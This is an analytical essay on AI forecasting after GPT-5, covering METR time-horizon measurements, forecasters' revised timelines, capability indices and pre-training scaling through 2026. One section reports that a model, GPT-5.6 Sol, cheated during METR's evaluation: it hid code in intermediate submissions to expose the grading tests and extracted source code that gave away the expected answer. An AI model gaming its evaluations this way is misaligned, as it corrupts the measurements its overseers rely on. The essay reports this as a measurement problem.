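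Until December 2025 the results were close to Greenblatt's forecast and to the long-run trend. Then Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, exceeded even the four-month line. With the bell curve from the worked example, its 12-hour horizon was about 12 times as likely under Greenblatt's doubling time as on a plateau. METR's errors are larger for such long horizons, and widening the curve from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the ratio to just under 4. Either ratio is much stronger evidence against a plateau than METR's first measurement of GPT-5 was.

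Few critics had predicted no improvement at all. Newport, for instance, expected gradual advances. If "gradual" means one doubling a year, Opus 4.6 should have reached a time horizon of about 5 hours, less than half of what METR measured.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the re-measurement, put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at around 3.5 months, which makes horizons about ten times longer each year. Greenblatt used a doubling time of 170 days, or 5.6 months. He needed 8.6 doublings to get from GPT-5's 80% horizon to a horizon of one working month, which took him to the second half of 2029. At four months per doubling, the same calculation gives the middle of 2028.

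### When the tasks became too easy

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, a very large model from Anthropic. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, because it had too few that the best models couldn't do.

Cheating made things worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge it, and in one task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

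| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A reader would infer from the first that progress had stopped after Opus 4.6, and from the last that it had accelerated enormously.

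METR used GPT-5.6 Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing ones. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but a result that METR interpreted using the trend can't also be evidence that the trend continued. From the spring of 2026, the horizon data are therefore no longer a clean test of the August forecasts.

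This happened sooner than people who followed these measurements closely had expected. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and that this improvement was becoming harder to measure.

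### Broader measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers many more subjects than METR's tasks and doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a retrospective recorded in July, Wiblin called it the single number he cared about most. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Wiblin found no sign of a later slowdown. He described GPT-5 as "bang on the existing capabilities trend" but "a massive flop" in the public imagination.

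Not every measure shows the same acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on an index built from WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The result is evidence against a general speed-up, but it still shows steady improvement.

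*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's series of posts begun in 2024, splits the index by company. It finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, after which Anthropic overtook OpenAI. If this is right, GPT-5 could not have revealed the next acceleration, because it happened at a different company. Judging the whole field by OpenAI made some sense in early 2025, when OpenAI's models largely were the frontier, but much less by the end of the year.

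### Why programmers changed their minds in December

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin dated the change to Opus 4.5. During December, tens of thousands of programmers used it through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and found that they could finally let it work on a substantial project unsupervised.

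Wiblin could not identify any breakthrough behind this. As far as he knew, the companies had made no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. His best explanation was that more training had lowered the chance of a mistake at each step.

Simple arithmetic shows why that could feel sudden. Suppose a project takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of such projects. Halving its error rate raises that to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. The agent has improved at a constant pace, but its user has switched from doing the work to delegating it.

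Public opinion swung sharply, against AI in August and in its favour in December, while the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the same rate. A forecaster who distrusted the August mood as evidence should also distrust the December one, but the December mood was accompanied by spending on AI products. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Wiblin put Anthropic's total annualised revenue at $47 billion in May. For comparison, Wildeford's raised forecast in August 2025 was $32 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined by the end of that year.

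### Pre-training and the forecast about GPT-6

OpenAI did return to pre-training. In an April 2026 interview quoted on the web page *GPT-6*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that became GPT-5.5 as "a new base" containing about two years of research. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Mowshowitz thought the improvement in OpenAI's base models began slightly earlier, with GPT-5.3, and called the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

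Epoch AI was probably right about GPT-6's training compute, since the GPT-6 series improved well beyond GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's record of log-perplexity. The record isn't proof, because it gives no compute figures and more efficient training can also lower log-perplexity. The broader prediction, that OpenAI would go back to improving its base models once the easy gains from post-training ran short, has held up well.

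The rival explanation in August was that bigger pre-training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. Anthropic's Mythos is strong evidence against that. Wiblin repeated rumours that it had about five times as many parameters as the company's previous Opus models. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in three months. Progress returned to the earlier pace with its successor, two months later. Wiblin concluded that each larger pre-training run gives a one-off jump, and that companies can do such a run every year or two as they get more chips.

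According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall much faster in February 2026. Some readers took this as a sign that AI had begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggested instead that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pre-training for two years. On this account, the company applied two years of ordinary research at once, then made a series of larger training runs with computing power it had previously been unable to use well.

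Other measures fit the catch-up story at least as well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December. In it, METR tries to explain why the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index called MCI show no break where OpenAI's log-perplexity does. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. It said the note was less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

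Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own pre-training curve and pointed out that such curves leave out reinforcement learning. This is a serious omission when judging GPT-5. If OpenAI had published its own curve in August 2025, it would have shown base models barely better than GPT-4's, and many people would have read that as proof of a plateau, even though GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4 at competition mathematics.

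### How forecasters moved back

In April 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier by almost as much as Kokotajlo had delayed his in August 2025. Their milestone this time was the *automated coder*, an AI good enough that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to reach than AGI, so the dates are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

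| Forecaster | Median for the automated coder, January 2026 | April 2026 | Estimated doubling time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | 5.5 months, then 4 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | 5.5 months, then 4.5 |

Most of their reasons came from METR: the larger task set, three newly measured models and a closer look at the existing data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. This estimate is rough because the group's model is more complicated, but it suggests that a sizeable part of his revision came from his impression of Opus 4.6. Anyone who objects to people lengthening their timelines because GPT-5 felt disappointing should examine this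 change just as critically.

The group's medians for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been December 2030 in January, so this change returned it to around the middle of 2029, slightly earlier than the date he announced after GPT-5. The group revised its dates again in August 2026, moving them only slightly earlier. By then it relied less on time horizons and more on estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers' work.

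Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year during the first half of 2026. He also withdrew one argument he had given for the longer timelines of 2025, that models were improving largely by thinking for longer and would soon cost more than people. A Redwood Research analysis had since found that successful AI runs on METR's tasks consistently cost about 3% as much as hiring a person, even as the tasks became longer. Models were writing far more, but mostly because the tasks were bigger.

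He was also still right that AI was much worse at messy work than at well-defined tasks. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks with clear instructions, the best models beat human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, AI graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. But when Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so this is not a very fair test. Wiblin's main complaint was that no existing test shows whether AI is improving more slowly at messy work or merely started further behind.

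In an essay on Wiblin's reading list, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timeline if Mythos had actually made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his views more. In October 2025 his interviews helped spread the view that AI needed some major new ingredient before it could do significant jobs. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

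Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel most. In 2025 AI was winning gold medals in a competition for school students, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel granted that AI was best at settling questions people had already posed, and quoted Toby Ord's observation that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions of its own. He argued that this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, which it can find out by experiment. People who doubt his conclusion usually doubt this step, because choosing which expensive experiments to run may require the same kind of judgement as asking powerful questions.

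Progress in mathematics since GPT-5 also gives reason to doubt forecasts based on early testers' reports. Litt's tests were among the best evidence for disappointment in August 2025, but they were in mathematics, the field where AI then advanced fastest. His report may have described GPT-5 accurately, but it was a poor guide to the following year's progress.

Some people now expect transformative AI very soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development isn't slowed. Others still expect a long wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Ege Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. But Erdil also put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better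 than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. After GPT-5, Greenblatt had given only a 15% chance of fully automating AI R&D by the start of 2029, which sounds like an easier milestone. So Erdil, one of the best-known advocates of long timelines, is now less sceptical about the near-term risk than Greenblatt was then.

### A bad update or an unlucky one

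A forecaster can reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong. To judge an update, we have to ask separately what the evidence supported at the time and what happened later.

| Conclusion in August 2025 | Did the evidence support it then? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress had not arrived | Yes. GPT-5 was far short of six or eight hours. | METR's figures passed eight hours with Opus 4.6, six months later. |
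| Horizons would double about every 170 days | Yes. It was between the rate for 2025 and the historical one. | Close until December, then too slow. |
| AI had reached a plateau | No. METR's result fitted steady progress slightly better. | Horizons more than tripled in six months. |
| Imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong" | No, unless "imminent" meant within about a year. | AGI did not arrive within a year, but several forecasters moved their dates earlier. |

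Greenblatt's cut to his 2029 forecast is the clearest case of a sound update that later evidence partly undid. He was right that the very fast progress he had found plausible in January wasn't happening, and later models did not change that. But he underestimated how quickly time horizons would keep doubling. METR's first results for GPT-5 had pointed towards the slower rate.

The worked example separates these two effects. After METR's first measurement, the forecaster still put the chance of a stall at about a quarter, and her forecast for full automation by 2029 was 17%. Opus 4.6's result almost rules out a stall, because an AI that had not improved since o3 would have had a horizon of two hours. The "very fast" hypothesis remains unlikely, because it predicted a horizon of more than 100 hours for the best models by then. She now assigns nearly all the probability to steady progress, and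 her forecast rises to 20%. That is still below her initial 24%, so the August cut was largely justified in hindsight. Her forecast would be higher if she thought four-month doublings made automation by 2029 more likely than seven-month doublings do, but her three crude hypotheses don't allow for that.

A reversal isn't proof of an error either. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and updates correctly until the answer is known, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting probability of 25%, that total is 0.1875. A cut of ten percentage points followed by a rise of ten adds 0.02, or about a ninth of the total, so a careful forecaster could make several such reversals. Repeated large swings that never bring her closer to certainty are more worrying.

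### Would following the trend line have been better?

Forecasters in August 2025 could have avoided the argument about GPT-5's reception by extending METR's trend line, but they had at least two lines to choose from. For the three models in the earlier table, the line with a seven-month doubling time missed the measured horizon by about 20% on average, the four-month line by 25%, and Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time by 17%. Greenblatt's error was the smallest, but with only three models, the differences are too small to show that his judgement was better than the mechanical rules.

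Both rules would have given better forecasts than expecting a plateau. The four-month line would also have given the best forecast for Opus 4.6, but it was hard to defend that August, when GPT-5 had just fallen below it. METR later found that its old tasks had led it to underestimate GPT-5, which helped anyone who had kept to that line anyway.

Forecasters also have to decide what horizon AI must reach before they can turn a trend line into a date. Kokotajlo moved his forecast by about half a year by lowering his requirement for an automated coder, without changing the trend line. Wiblin listed four questions that forecasters can't answer by extrapolation: how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself, whether it lacks some ability that current training can't supply, how much AI improves at messy work when trained on checkable tasks, and whether a shortage of chips would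 hold back research even after AI had replaced the researchers. He thought these questions explained most of the gap between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and those who expect it 15 to 25 years from now.
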